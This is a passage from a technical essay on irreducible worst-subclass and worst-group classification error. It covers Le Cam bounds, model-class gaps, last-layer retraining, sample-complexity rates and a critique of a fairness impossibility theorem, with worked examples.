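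The lower bound comes from giving each superclass a total weight of one half and dividing that weight among its subclasses to form the two closest mixtures, $\mu$ and $\nu$. The Bayes error is then $\tfrac12 \int \min\{\mu, \nu\}\, dx$, which equals $(1-t)/2$. Statisticians call this bound Le Cam's inequality, and *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) states it for both single distributions and mixtures.

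For the upper bound, a coin toss always has a worst-subclass error of one half. The $1-t$ comes from a theorem about the sum of a classifier's worst error on the subclasses of superclass 0 and its worst error on those of superclass 1. The lowest possible value of this sum is exactly $1-t$. Neither error can be larger than the sum, so the classifier that achieves this minimum has a worst-subclass error of at most $1-t$. According to *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026), Charles Kraft published the theorem in 1955 and credited it to Lucien Le Cam.

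These bounds are never more than a factor of two apart, and the floor can lie at or near either one. The two normal distributions above are mirror images of each other, so the best classifier splits the sum evenly and the floor equals the lower bound. For an example near the upper bound, suppose that every red case gives reading 1, while blue cases give reading 1 with probability $s$ and reading 2 otherwise. Here $1 - t = s$. The classifier should answer "blue" at reading 2. If it answers "red" at reading 1 with probability $q$, its error is $1-q$ on red and $sq$ on blue. These errors are equal when $q = 1/(1+s)$, which gives a floor of $s/(1+s)$. For $s = 1\%$, the floor is 0.99%, while the lower and upper bounds are 0.5% and 1%.

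A proposed floor is easy to verify given a classifier and a set of weights on the subclasses. If the classifier has a worst-subclass error of 30% and the weights have a Bayes error of 30%, the floor is 30%. Larsson and colleagues give a version of this check for the sum of the two worst errors, and it works even in some problems with infinitely many subclasses. In one of their examples, each case is a score between 0 and 1. To fill in numbers, suppose that red contains every possible subclass whose mean score is at most 0.3, and blue contains every possible subclass whose mean score is at least 0.7. A classifier that answers "blue" with probability equal to the score has an error of at most 30% on every subclass. No classifier can do better, because red and blue each contain a subclass in which every score is either 0 or 1, with 30% of the red scores and 70% of the blue scores equal to 1.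 The distance between these two subclasses is 0.4, so Le Cam's inequality gives a floor of at least 30%.

### Why pairwise checks understate the floor

Comparing each red subclass with each blue one and taking the worst pair can give a badly wrong value for the floor. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, point 1 and point 2. Red is spread evenly over both, all of Blue-A is on point 1, and all of Blue-B is on point 2.

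With only Red and Blue-A, a classifier should answer "red" at point 2, where Blue-A never occurs. If it answers "red" at point 1 with probability $q$, its error is $(1-q)/2$ on Red and $q$ on Blue-A. Both errors equal $1/3$ when $q = 1/3$. With weights of $2/3$ on Red and $1/3$ on Blue-A, the Bayes error is also $1/3$, so no classifier can get both errors below $1/3$, and this is the floor for the pair. By symmetry, the floor is also $1/3$ for Red and Blue-B.

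With all three subclasses, the classifier can no longer safely answer "red" at point 2. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that it answers "red" at the two points:

$$e_{\text{Blue-A}} = q_1, \qquad e_{\text{Blue-B}} = q_2, \qquad e_{\text{Red}} = 1 - \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}.$$

An even mixture of Blue-A and Blue-B has the same distribution as Red, so $t$ is zero. If both blue errors are below $1/2$, the red error must therefore be above $1/2$. The floor is $1/2$, no better than a coin toss. The least favorable weights are $1/2$ for Red and $1/4$ for each blue subclass.

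The contrast grows with the number of points. If Red is spread evenly over 99 points and each point has its own blue subclass, then each blue subclass shares only one point with Red, and the floor for Red and any one blue subclass is 1%. The floor for the whole task is still 50%, because an even mixture of the blue subclasses is again identical to Red.

Pairwise floors are not useless, though. If no pair has a floor above $h$, and neither of the two superclasses has more than $n$ subclasses, then $H^* \le nh$. The reason is that the smaller of two sums is never larger than the sum of all the pairwise minima, so

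$$B(w) \le \sum_{a \text{ in } 0}\ \sum_{b \text{ in } 1} \int \min\{w_a p_a(x),\, w_b p_b(x)\}\, dx \le \sum_{a \text{ in } 0}\ \sum_{b \text{ in } 1} (w_a + w_b)\, h \le nh.$$

With five subclasses on each side and pairwise floors of at most 0.1%, the overall floor is at most 0.5%. With 99 subclasses and pairwise floors of 1%, the bound is 99%, which is too loose to be useful.

Sometimes a single pair of distributions represents the whole problem, but they may be mixtures that match no actual subclass. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a condition under which the best worst-case test between two sets of distributions uses one fixed member of each set, comparing their densities at the observed input and deciding by the ratio. The condition holds for the neighborhoods statisticians usually draw around a distribution they know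 only approximately. An arbitrary list of subclasses may not satisfy it, and then the mixtures that represent the problem can change with the total weight on each superclass.

### A positive floor can be negligible

Normal distributions have positive density everywhere, so any two of them overlap and the floor is never exactly zero. For two subclasses with different labels, a standard deviation of 1 and means $d$ apart, the best cut is halfway between the means and

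$$H^* = \Phi(-d/2),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Distance between means, $d$ | Floor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.13% |

At $d = 6$ the classifier gets about one case in 740 wrong. In most real datasets, mislabeled cases would then matter more than overlap. The floor is even lower in the imbalance example from Sohoni and colleagues, which has four tight clouds. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is positive but below $10^{-185}$.

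So a task's inherent hardness usually matters only if it is large compared with the error that people observe and want to reduce. Data can hardly show whether it is exactly zero, because a finite sample cannot distinguish two distributions that never overlap from two that overlap once in a trillion cases.

### What better inputs do

More informative inputs can lower $H^*$, although more training examples cannot. Suppose again that $d = 2$, and add a second reading of each case, with the same means as the first and independent noise. The average of the two readings keeps all the information they give about the label. Its mean still differs by 2 between red and blue, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt2$, so the floor drops from 15.9% to $\Phi(-\sqrt2)$, or 7.9%. With $n$ independent readings, the floor is $\Phi(-\sqrt n)$, which is 2.3% for four readings and 0.13% for nine.

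For any two different distributions, not only normal ones, Polyanskiy and Wu show that the total variation distance between $n$ independent readings from one and $n$ from the other approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. By the bounds above, the floor for a pair of subclasses also approaches 0 exponentially fast.

An exact copy of the first reading, on the other hand, does not lower the floor. The copy can be produced from the first reading, so a classifier that uses both can do no more than a classifier that uses one. More generally, one set of inputs is at least as informative as another if some procedure, possibly random, can generate the second from the first without knowing which subclass the case belongs to. Any combination of subclass error rates attainable with the second set is then attainable with the first, so the first set's floor cannot be higher than the second's. This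 rule is due to David Blackwell. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) use it in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* to separate unfairness caused by the data distribution from unfairness caused by the choice of model.

Real measurements tend to fall somewhere between a copy and an independent reading, because their noise is correlated. For $d = 2$:

| Second input | Floor |
|---|---|
| None, or an exact copy | 15.9% |
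| Same means, noise correlation 0.9 | 15.2% |
| Same means, noise correlation 0.5 | 12.4% |
| Same means, independent noise | 7.9% |
| No difference in means, noise correlation 0.9 | 1.1% |

Correlated noise limits how far repeated readings can lower the floor. If every pair of readings has a noise correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them only lowers the floor to 7.9%, the same as two independent readings. For example, ten photographs of a mole taken with the same camera in the same light may add little to the first one.

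The second input in the last row has the same distribution for red and blue, so on its own it has a floor of 50%. But it consists mostly of the noise that spoils the first reading, so subtracting 0.9 times the second reading from the first removes most of that noise. Testing each candidate input on its own would reject this one, even though it is the most useful in the table. In practice, a photograph of a gray card could help correct for the lighting in a photograph of a mole taken in the same light.

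A second reading can help even more when many subclasses together hide the difference between the labels. In the example with 99 points, one reading leaves a floor of 50%. Two independent readings from a blue subclass always land on the same point, but two from Red do so only once in 99 times. Answering "red" whenever the readings differ, and occasionally when they match, lowers the floor to 1%. Larsson and colleagues discuss the limiting case, where one superclass is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the other has a separate subclass for each point in it. There, no classifier beats a coin toss with one reading, but a perfect classifier exists with two.

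Sohoni and colleagues expect more informative inputs to improve both overall and worst-case performance. However, a new input that is informative only about subclasses with zero weight may reduce the average error without lowering the floor. To lower the floor, the input has to help with the binding subclasses.

Data missing at random raise the floor. If 20% of the readings at $d = 2$ are missing regardless of subclass, the classifier has to guess on those cases, and the floor rises from 15.9% to 22.7%. But if 20% of the red readings are missing and none of the blue ones are, a missing reading shows that the case is red, and the floor falls to about 14.2%. The colored patches in the skin-lesion archive reveal the label in much the same way, so they can lower the floor for the archive without lowering it for a clinic that also photographs malignant lesions with patches.

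## What a limited model class and limited data add

A trained model usually has a higher worst-subclass error than $H^*$, even with good inputs. The model class may lack a classifier that reaches $H^*$, and training may miss the best classifier that the class does contain. Let $W(f)$ be the worst-subclass error of a classifier $f$. If training returns $\hat f$ from the class $F$, then

$$W(\hat f) = H^* + \big[H(F) - H^*\big] + \big[W(\hat f) - H(F)\big].$$

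We call the first bracket the model-class gap and the second the excess. Neither can be negative, since $F$ is part of the class of all classifiers and no member of $F$ has an error below $H(F)$.

| Part of the error | What can lower it |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted floor, $H^*$ | More informative inputs |
| Model-class gap, $H(F) - H^*$ | A richer model class, or better features for the same kind of model |
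| Excess, $W(\hat f) - H(F)$ | More data, subclass labels, a better training objective or a better search |

A model's error rates show only the sum of $H(F)$ and the excess, such as the skin-lesion network's 46.3%. A richer class can lower $H(F)$ but never raise it. However, its best member is often harder to find, so the excess may grow.

### One dataset with four floors

The model-class gap can account for the whole floor. Suppose that every Blue-A case has the reading $-1$, every Red case has the reading 0 and every Blue-B case has the reading $+1$. The reading reveals the color, so $H^* = 0$. The floor of a restricted class can still be anywhere from 0% to 100%:

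| Model class | Floor |
|---|---|
| Single cuts, with either color on either side | 100% |
| Logistic models that answer at random, with the probabilities they compute | 50% |
| Random mixtures of single cuts | 33.3% |
| Rules that can mark off an interval | 0% |

From left to right, the correct answers are blue, red, blue. The color changes twice, but a single cut allows only one change, so every cut gets at least one of the three readings wrong. All the cases in a subclass share one reading, so a cut that gets a reading wrong has 100% error on the subclass with that reading.

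A logistic model predicts "red" with probability $\sigma(a + bx)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its errors are $\sigma(a-b)$ on Blue-A, $\sigma(a+b)$ on Blue-B and $1-\sigma(a)$ on Red. Either $a-b$ or $a+b$ is at least $a$, so one of the two blue errors is at least $\sigma(a)$. The worst error is therefore at least the larger of $\sigma(a)$ and $1-\sigma(a)$, and so at least one half. Setting $a = b = 0$ makes every prediction a coin toss, and the worst error is then exactly one half.

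For mixtures, note that the three subclass errors of any single cut add up to at least 1. The same is true of any average of cuts, so the largest of the three errors is at least 1/3. To reach 1/3, choose with equal probability among these rules:

- blue below $-0.5$ and red above, which fails only on Blue-B
- red below $0.5$ and blue above, which fails only on Blue-A
- always blue, which is a cut beyond all the data and fails only on Red.

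Finally, the rule "red between $-0.5$ and $0.5$" makes no mistakes.

Mixtures of cuts do better than logistic models here because a logistic model's probability of "red" can only rise or only fall as the reading increases. In the mixture above, that probability goes from 1/3 to 2/3 and back to 1/3. A majority vote among the same three rules reaches zero error because it is an interval rule. A single cut on $x^2$ also reaches zero. Squaring the reading adds no information, so it cannot change $H^*$, but it lowers the floor for single cuts from 100% to 0%. The feature-extracting layers of a neural network can help a simple final classifier in the same way.

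The example also shows that the floor of a restricted class can be far above the highest average error an opponent can force. For single cuts, the opponent's best choice is three equally common subclasses, which forces an average error of 1/3, while the floor is 1.

### Each group alone and all groups together

The third theorem in *No-Free-Fairness* concerns limited model classes. Take a group $b$ that makes up a share $p_b$ of the population, and let $a_b^*$ be the lowest error on that group of any classifier in the class. Assume that $a_b^*$ is positive. For a classifier $h$ with average error $a(h)$, let $\varepsilon$ be its error outside the group divided by its error inside it. Then

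$$a(h) \ge \begin{cases} \varepsilon\, a_b^* & \text{if } \varepsilon \le 1 \\ (1-p_b)\,\varepsilon\, a_b^* & \text{if } \varepsilon > 1. \end{cases}$$

This is the paper's first theorem again, with the minimum taken over the model class instead of over all decision rules. The proof writes the average error as the group's own error times $p_b + (1-p_b)\varepsilon$, and the group's own error is at least $a_b^*$. Stopping there would give a slightly stronger bound,

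$$a(h) \ge a_b^*\,\big[p_b + (1-p_b)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

For example, if no classifier in the class gets below 20% error on the group, any classifier in the class with equal errors inside and outside the group has an average error of at least 20%.

The theorem treats each group separately, so it misses floors that arise because one classifier has to handle all the groups. In the three-point example, each subclass taken alone has a cut that classifies it perfectly, so every $a_b^*$ is zero and the theorem does not apply. Yet the joint floor for single cuts is 100%. Every $a_b^*$ is also zero for subclasses in general if the model class contains the constant answers, because each subclass has only one label. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for groups that contain both labels.

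*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives an example with a reliable and a spurious feature. A linear classifier built for one subgroup has an error of 1.3%, but a single linear classifier for both subgroups has a worst-subgroup error of at least 15.9%. The paper proposes a network with separate classifiers for easy and hard cases and argues that they remove this 14.6-point gap.

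They cannot do so in the paper's own example, because the gap does not come from the model class. Suppose the two subgroups are equally common and each is evenly split between the labels. The spurious feature then points toward the correct label only half of the time, so it carries no information about the label. The best possible classifier uses only the other feature and has an average error of 15.9%. No classifier, however complex, can have a lower error on both subgroups, so $H^*$ is already 15.9% and the model-class gap is zero. Separate classifiers could reach 1.3% only if something besides these two features showed which classifier to use for a new case.

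### Frozen features and a retrained last layer

The last layer of a typical image network is a linear classifier on features that the earlier layers compute. In last-layer retraining, engineers train the whole network as usual, then freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on held-out data. The class $F$ is now the set of linear classifiers on these fixed features.

Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, worked out what the retrained last layer achieves with unlimited data when the features are Gaussian. Two labels and two domains, such as land and water backgrounds, give four subclasses. All four have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and their means form a parallelogram. One side, $\Delta_D$, is the difference in means between the labels, and the other, $\Delta_C$, is the difference between the domains.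 Training minimizes squared error.

They compared ordinary training with three remedies: giving each subclass the same total weight, discarding data until all subclasses are equally large (downsampling), and averaging pairs of examples that share a label but come from different domains (mixup). The first two always have the same solution, whatever the distribution. If $\Delta_C^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta_D = 0$, which roughly means that the label and the domain affect the features in unrelated directions, all three remedies have the same worst-subclass error, and ordinary training has a higher one unless the subclasses are equally common. Their formulas then simplify to

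$$W = \Phi\left(-\tfrac12\sqrt{\Delta_D^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta_D}\right).$$

This is also the unrestricted floor for two subclasses with different labels in the same domain, so under these assumptions the linear last layer has no model-class gap and the remedies leave no excess. In the paper's simulated example, each of the two rare subclasses makes up 1/64 of the population. The formulas give a floor of 0.26% and a worst-subclass error of 18.6% for ordinary training, and the whole difference is excess.

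On real photographs, the features are not Gaussian and the floor is unknown, but comparing classifiers still gives an upper bound on it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. With the same frozen features, Welfert and colleagues measured a worst-subclass error of 56.7% for an ordinary last layer and 19.3% after downsampling. Apart from sampling error, the floor for linear classifiers on these features is therefore at most 19.3%, and at least 37 of the 56.7 points were excess.

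Retraining can help even if the engineers do nothing to balance the held-out data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains to how balanced that data is. Retraining did no better than ordinary training when the subclass proportions were the same as in the training set, and much better when they were more even. Two methods that seemed to work without subclass labels balanced the subclasses indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples on which the first model did badly. The experiments did not support the researchers' initial explanation, which was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class contract toward a single point. They had suspected that new data might give a better boundary because its features would not be contracted in this way.

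All of this lowers the excess but does not change $H(F)$. If the frozen layers have not learned the features that distinguish the labels, a new last layer cannot supply them.

Low worst-subclass accuracy with frozen features does not prove that the features are at fault. Waterbirds is a set of images of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In *Discovering Latent Groups*, worst-subclass accuracy on Waterbirds was 42.3% when only new classifiers were trained on top of a frozen pretrained network, compared with 88.0% when the whole network was trainable. The paper concludes that the frozen features cannot separate the hard cases. But *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 88.7% on Waterbirds after retraining only the last layer on features from general pretraining, without further training the earlier layers on bird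 pictures. If the two pretrained networks are comparable, a good linear classifier on such features exists, and most of the shortfall in the 42.3% result is excess error above the lowest the model class can reach.

### Do larger models help?

A model class that contains a smaller one cannot have a higher floor, but the trained model can still get worse. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* compared retraining different amounts of the same network on balanced data, with these worst-subclass accuracies:

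| Retrained part | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |

Each row's model class contains the one above it, so the floor cannot rise from one row to the next. Accuracy on CelebA still dropped by 5.3 points between the first row and the last, so the excess must have grown by at least that much, again apart from sampling error.

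Richer classifiers helped a little in *Discovering Latent Groups*, where the earlier layers were also trainable. Replacing linear classifiers with small nonlinear networks raised worst-subclass accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on Waterbirds and from 83.8% to 85.3% on CelebA. On handwritten digits with misleading colors, it rose from 59.0% to 68.2%, but the linear result varied by about 20 points between runs.

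Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived a formula that makes the trade-off exact in a simple case. There are two classes, which serve as the subclasses. Their features are normally distributed with independent unit noise, and their means are $2s$ apart, so $H^*$ is $\Phi(-s)$ and a linear classifier reaches it. Training fits a last layer with $d$ features to $n$ cases by minimizing squared error, with extra weight on the rarer class. If the two classes have shares $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, the best weight gives

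$$W = \Phi\left(-\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{\Delta + s^2}}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{d}{4n}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_+} + \frac{1}{\pi_-}\right).$$

The formula is exact as $d$ and $n$ both go to infinity in a fixed ratio, so it is an approximation for real datasets. It also assumes that raising the weight on one class lowers that class's error and raises the other's, as happened in the paper's simulations.

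Take $s = 2$, 500 features and a rare class that makes up 20% of the cases:

| Training cases | Worst-class error | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 9.6% | 7.4 points |
| 2,500 | 5.5% | 3.2 points |
| 5,000 | 3.6% | 1.3 points |
| 25,000 | 2.5% | 0.2 points |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 0 |

At 2,500 cases, the best weight on the rare class is 7, while the usual choice, the ratio of the class sizes, is 4. The difference matters little here, since a weight of 4 gives an error of 5.6%. But with no extra weight the error is 9.4%, and downsampling only reduces it to 9.1% because it discards 60% of the data. Below 1,250 cases, the rare class has the higher error at every weight.

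Doubling the number of features to 1,000 while keeping 5,000 cases raises the worst-class error from 3.6% to 5.5% if the new features carry no signal. To keep the error at 3.6%, the new features would have to lower the floor from 2.3% to about 1.3%. Without more data, a larger model therefore reduces the worst error only if its added features carry a good deal of signal.

Another obstacle to using larger deep networks is that they respond less to loss weights than smaller ones, according to two earlier studies cited by Stromberg and colleagues. This is probably because a network that fits every training example has little loss left to reweight, which also hampers group DRO in large networks.

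### How much data it takes

More data of the same kind can bring a model's worst-subclass error closer to $H(F)$ but never below it. In multi-distribution learning, a learner can draw cases from any of $k$ distributions, such as the subclasses, and has to find a classifier whose error on every one of them is at most $H(F) + \epsilon$. The number of cases it needs depends on the VC dimension $d$ of $F$, the size of the largest set of inputs that $F$ can label in every possible way. For single cuts on a line, $d$ is 2, because no cut can label three points blue, red, blue.

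Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, summarize the known rates. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the learner needs

$$\frac{d+k}{\epsilon} \ \text{ cases if } H(F) = 0, \qquad \frac{d+k}{\epsilon^2} \ \text{ cases in general.}$$

The number of subclasses adds to the complexity of the model class, rather than multiplying it, in the formula for how many examples are needed. For a class of complexity $d = 1{,}000$, with $k = 20$ subclasses and $\epsilon = 5\%$, the general formula gives about 400,000 examples, while training a separate classifier for each subclass would take about 8 million. Both figures leave out constants, so only the comparison between them is meaningful.

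*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) shows that about $(d+k)(H(F)+\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ cases suffice, which covers the range between the two rates. A learner may therefore need 26 times as many cases to get within one percentage point of the floor when the floor is 25% as when it is zero. The paper's algorithm returns a randomized classifier, so the lowest worst-subclass error it can reach is the floor for mixtures of classifiers in $F$, which can be lower than $H(F)$.

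Learning can take more cases when the groups have noisy labels. Hanashiro and colleagues assume that one classifier in $F$ gives the most likely label for every input in every group, and that this label is wrong with probability at most $\eta$, which is below one half. With a single group and a fixed $\eta$, about $d/\epsilon$ cases are enough. With $k$ groups and a noise level of 1/4, they prove that every learner needs at least that many and, for each group, a further $1/\epsilon^2$ or $d/\epsilon$ cases, whichever is fewer (again up to constants). The learner needs the extra cases to check its error rate on each group, because telling a rate of 25% from one of 25% plus $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ cases. It can avoid this check if the class is so simple that learning each group separately takes fewer cases. True subclasses don't require these extra cases, because every case in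 a subclass has the same correct label, so under these assumptions the noise must be zero and the faster rate applies.

Group DRO minimizes a loss rather than the number of mistakes. For convex losses, *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) reports upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest worst-group loss. With $K$ groups, both are of order $(G^2D^2 + K)/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ limits the size of the parameters and $G$ limits how steeply the loss can change with them. The lower bound relies on groups whose losses are nearly equal whatever the parameters are, which Nguyen and colleagues consider rare in practice. If, for every setting of the parameters, a set of at most $\beta$ groups has losses at least $\lambda$ above all the others, then $\beta$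 can replace $K$. This requires additional samples, whose number grows with $1/\lambda^2$ but does not depend on $\epsilon$. Their experiments on real data found such gaps around the best parameters. However, $\beta$ can't be smaller than the number of groups that tie for the highest loss at the optimum.

These results assume that the learner can request cases from any subclass. In a fixed random sample, a subclass that makes up 1% of the population supplies only about one case in a hundred.

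GEORGE has to manage without subclass labels altogether. Sohoni and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, its worst-subclass loss exceeds the lowest possible in $F$ by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as for group DRO with the true labels. The assumptions are that

- each subclass has its own distinct Gaussian distribution in a feature space to which the method has access
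- the method knows how many subclasses there are, and estimates them with a particular algorithm for Gaussian mixtures
- the loss and the model change at a limited rate, and the parameters are bounded
- training finds the exact minimum of the estimated worst-subclass loss.

The rate also leaves out a factor that grows as the smallest subclass gets rarer. The proof multiplies any error in estimating the distributions by up to $3M/\pi_{\min}$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\pi_{\min}$ is the estimated share of the smallest subclass. At a share of 1%, this factor is $300M$. The theorem also requires soft assignments, in which an example can belong partly to several clusters, but the reported experiments used hard clusters because they worked better.

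Access to a good feature space is probably the assumption that matters most in practice. On CelebA, GEORGE's worst-subclass accuracy was 53.7% when it clustered its own features and 87.3% when it clustered those of a stronger pretrained network. Group DRO trained with the true subclass labels reached 89.3%.

### Excess that more data does not remove

The GEORGE guarantee is about loss, and the classifier with the lowest worst-subclass loss does not always have the lowest worst-subclass error. Suppose all blue cases have the reading 1, while 90% of red cases have the reading $-1$ and 10% have the reading 100. A cut at 0 misclassifies only the red cases at 100, so its worst-subclass error is 10%, the lowest any single cut can reach.

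Suppose group DRO fits a linear score $a + bx$, with positive scores meaning "blue", by minimizing the larger of the two subclasses' average logistic losses. With $a = b = 0$, both losses are $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = -0.01$, they fall to 0.673 for blue and 0.684 for red, so both must be below $\ln 2$ at the optimum. For blue, this requires $a + b > 0$. For red, it requires $a + 9.1b < 0$, because the mean red reading is 9.1 and the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average. Subtracting the first condition from the second gives $8.1b < 0$, so $b$ is negative. The fitted rule therefore predicts "blue" at every reading up to 1, including $-1$, and gets 90% of the red cases wrong. Group DRO with this loss has an excess of 80 points even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

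The outlying readings are deliberately extreme. In milder cases the lowest loss and the lowest error may nearly coincide, but a guarantee about one does not automatically apply to the other.

Computation can also be a limit, because a dataset may contain enough information to identify a good classifier even when there is no fast way to find it. The known algorithms that need the least data for multi-distribution learning return random mixtures of classifiers, and Hanashiro and colleagues cite a proof that turning these into single deterministic classifiers is computationally hard. They also note that even with one distribution, when label noise varies from input to input, current fast algorithms generally match only a known upper limit on the noise. For a broad family of algorithms, matching the true Bayes error takes more than polynomial time.

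### Does fairness require exponentially more data?

*No-Free-Fairness* claims that strict fairness can make the data requirement exponential. If true, this would be far more data than any of the rates above require. The claim rests on the paper's second theorem and a corollary to it.

The setting is noise-free, so a perfect classifier exists. The paper measures disparity by the ratio

$$\varepsilon_S = \frac{\text{error outside the group}}{\max\{\text{error inside the group},\, c\}},$$

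where the constant $c$, between 0 and 1, keeps the denominator from becoming tiny. According to the theorem, for every learner and every sample size $n$ there is some task on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. To prove this, the paper divides the inputs outside the group into at least $2n$ equally likely cells and gives each cell a random label. A sample of $n$ cases leaves at least half of the cells unseen, and on those any learner is wrong half of the time. The expected error outside the group is therefore at least 1/4, and since the denominator is at most 1, so is the expected ratio.

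The proof shows that no learner can be accurate on every possible task. The paper concludes from it that finite data make unequal performance unavoidable, but that doesn't follow, because a ratio of 1, which means equal errors, also satisfies the bound. For example, a learner that always tosses a coin has an error of 50% inside and outside the group on every task, so its ratio is exactly 1 when $c$ is at most one half. The argument also works for a group of any size, so it doesn't depend on the group being rare.

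The corollary lets $c$ depend on the sample size:

$$\inf_{\mathcal A}\ \sup_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[a(\mathcal A(S))\big] \ \ge\ \frac{1-p_b}{4}\, c(n).$$

The left side is the expected average error of the best learner $\mathcal A$ on the task $P$ that is worst for it. If $c(n) = 1/\log n$, the right side falls very slowly. The paper concludes that a learner that must meet this level of fairness needs a number of cases exponential in $1/\nu$ to reduce its average error to $\nu$.

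This does not follow, because $c(n)$ does not appear on the left side. The paper uses $c(n)$ to measure disparity, and it does not constrain the learner. The inequality holds for every $c(n)$ up to 1, so it is strongest when $c(n) = 1$. The proof of the theorem already gives that version, because the error outside the group is at least 1/4 and cases outside the group make up $1-p_b$ of the population. For a group with a 10% share and a million training cases, the lower bound is 1.6% with $c(n) = 1/\ln n$ and 22.5% with the version from the proof.

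That stronger bound is the ordinary no-free-lunch result, which applies equally to learners that ignore fairness. No number of cases is enough for all tasks, because the task may be chosen after the sample size, with ever more cells, so the bound isn't an exponential data requirement either. Restricting the model class removes the problem. If $F$ has finite VC dimension $d$ and contains a perfect classifier, about $(d+k)/\epsilon$ cases bring the error on each of $k$ groups down to $\epsilon$, so the errors of any two groups differ by at most $\epsilon$.

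The paper is right that the ratio between two groups' errors can behave differently from the difference. If one group's error falls like $1/n$ and the other's like $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of cases, the difference shrinks to zero while the ratio grows without limit. With a million cases, the errors could be one in a million and one in a trillion, a ratio of a million, although both groups would be getting almost perfect answers.

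## Groups that contain both labels

A subclass is hard only relative to subclasses with a different label, because a classifier that always predicts the subclass's own label makes no errors on it. A group such as women, however, contains both benign and malignant cases. If 30% of the women whose lesions have one exact appearance have cancer, every classifier makes mistakes on women, even one used only on women. So each group $g$ has its own Bayes error $b_g$, the lowest error any classifier can reach on that group alone.

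The unrestricted floor for groups is defined the same way as for subclasses, except that the worst case is taken over groups. It cannot be lower than the largest $b_g$. Whether it is higher depends on whether the classifier can tell which group a case belongs to.

### Visible and hidden membership

Suppose first that the inputs reveal group membership. An unrestricted classifier can return the most common label among cases with each input. This minimizes the error at every input, and therefore on every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The floor is then the largest per-group Bayes error, $\max_g b_g$.

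If membership is hidden, the floor can be higher. Suppose that all cases have the same input value, and that 90% of group A and 20% of group B are positive. A classifier that sees membership answers "positive" for A and "negative" for B, with errors of 10% and 20%, so the floor is 20%. A classifier that doesn't see it can only answer "positive" with some probability $q$ for everyone:

$$e_A = 0.9 - 0.8q, \qquad e_B = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

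Both errors are 50% at $q = \tfrac12$, and any other $q$ makes one of them worse. The floor is therefore 50%.

Hiding group membership does not raise the floor when the groups share the same best answer. If 60% of group B were positive instead of 20%, "positive" would be the best answer for both groups, and the floor would be 40% whether or not membership was hidden.

The floor also depends on whether we measure error over groups or subclasses. Splitting A and B by label gives four subclasses. Their floor is 50% even when membership is visible, because A's positive and negative cases look exactly alike. Papers on Waterbirds and CelebA often report "worst-group" accuracy for combinations of a label and an attribute, such as blond men. These are subclasses, so their scores are not comparable with the worst error over groups such as men and women.

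Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, call the difference between the hidden and visible floors the benefit of splitting. They show this benefit is largest when two groups have similar inputs but different relationships between input and label, as A and B do. They mostly measure the distance between a predicted probability and the group's true rate rather than the error rate. On that scale the benefit in the example is 35 points instead of 30, because a shared prediction of 55% is 35 points from both 90% and 20%, while separate predictions can be exact.

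More data or a different model class cannot remove this difference. With limited data, however, separate classifiers can do worse than a shared one, because the smaller group may have too few cases to train on. The law can also rule out separate classifiers. Wang, Hsu and colleagues note that using a sensitive attribute can be illegal in hiring, whereas the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders consider an applicant's age if they do so fairly.

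Other inputs can reveal a person's group even when the attribute is left out. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) discusses groups whose other inputs barely overlap, so those inputs nearly always identify the group. An optimal classifier then does about as well without the attribute as with it.

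### Why the best classifier can have unequal errors

Two groups can have different Bayes errors even if the same rule is best for both. Suppose there are two input values, and in both groups 90% of cases with the first value and 60% of cases with the second are positive. The best answer is always "positive". If 80% of group A has the first value but only 20% of group B does, the errors are

$$e_A = 0.8(0.1) + 0.2(0.4) = 16\%, \qquad e_B = 0.2(0.1) + 0.8(0.4) = 34\%.$$

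No classifier has a lower error on either group, even when given the group as an input. B has more cases that are hard to predict.

Pfohl and colleagues examined several ways groups can differ. In each case, an optimal classifier can perform better on some groups than on others. They suggest reweighting the whole population to have the same mix of inputs as one group. If the reweighted error matches the group's own error, the mix explains why the group's error differs from the population's. In the example above, only the mix of inputs differs, and giving the population B's mix raises its error to 34%, the same as B's.

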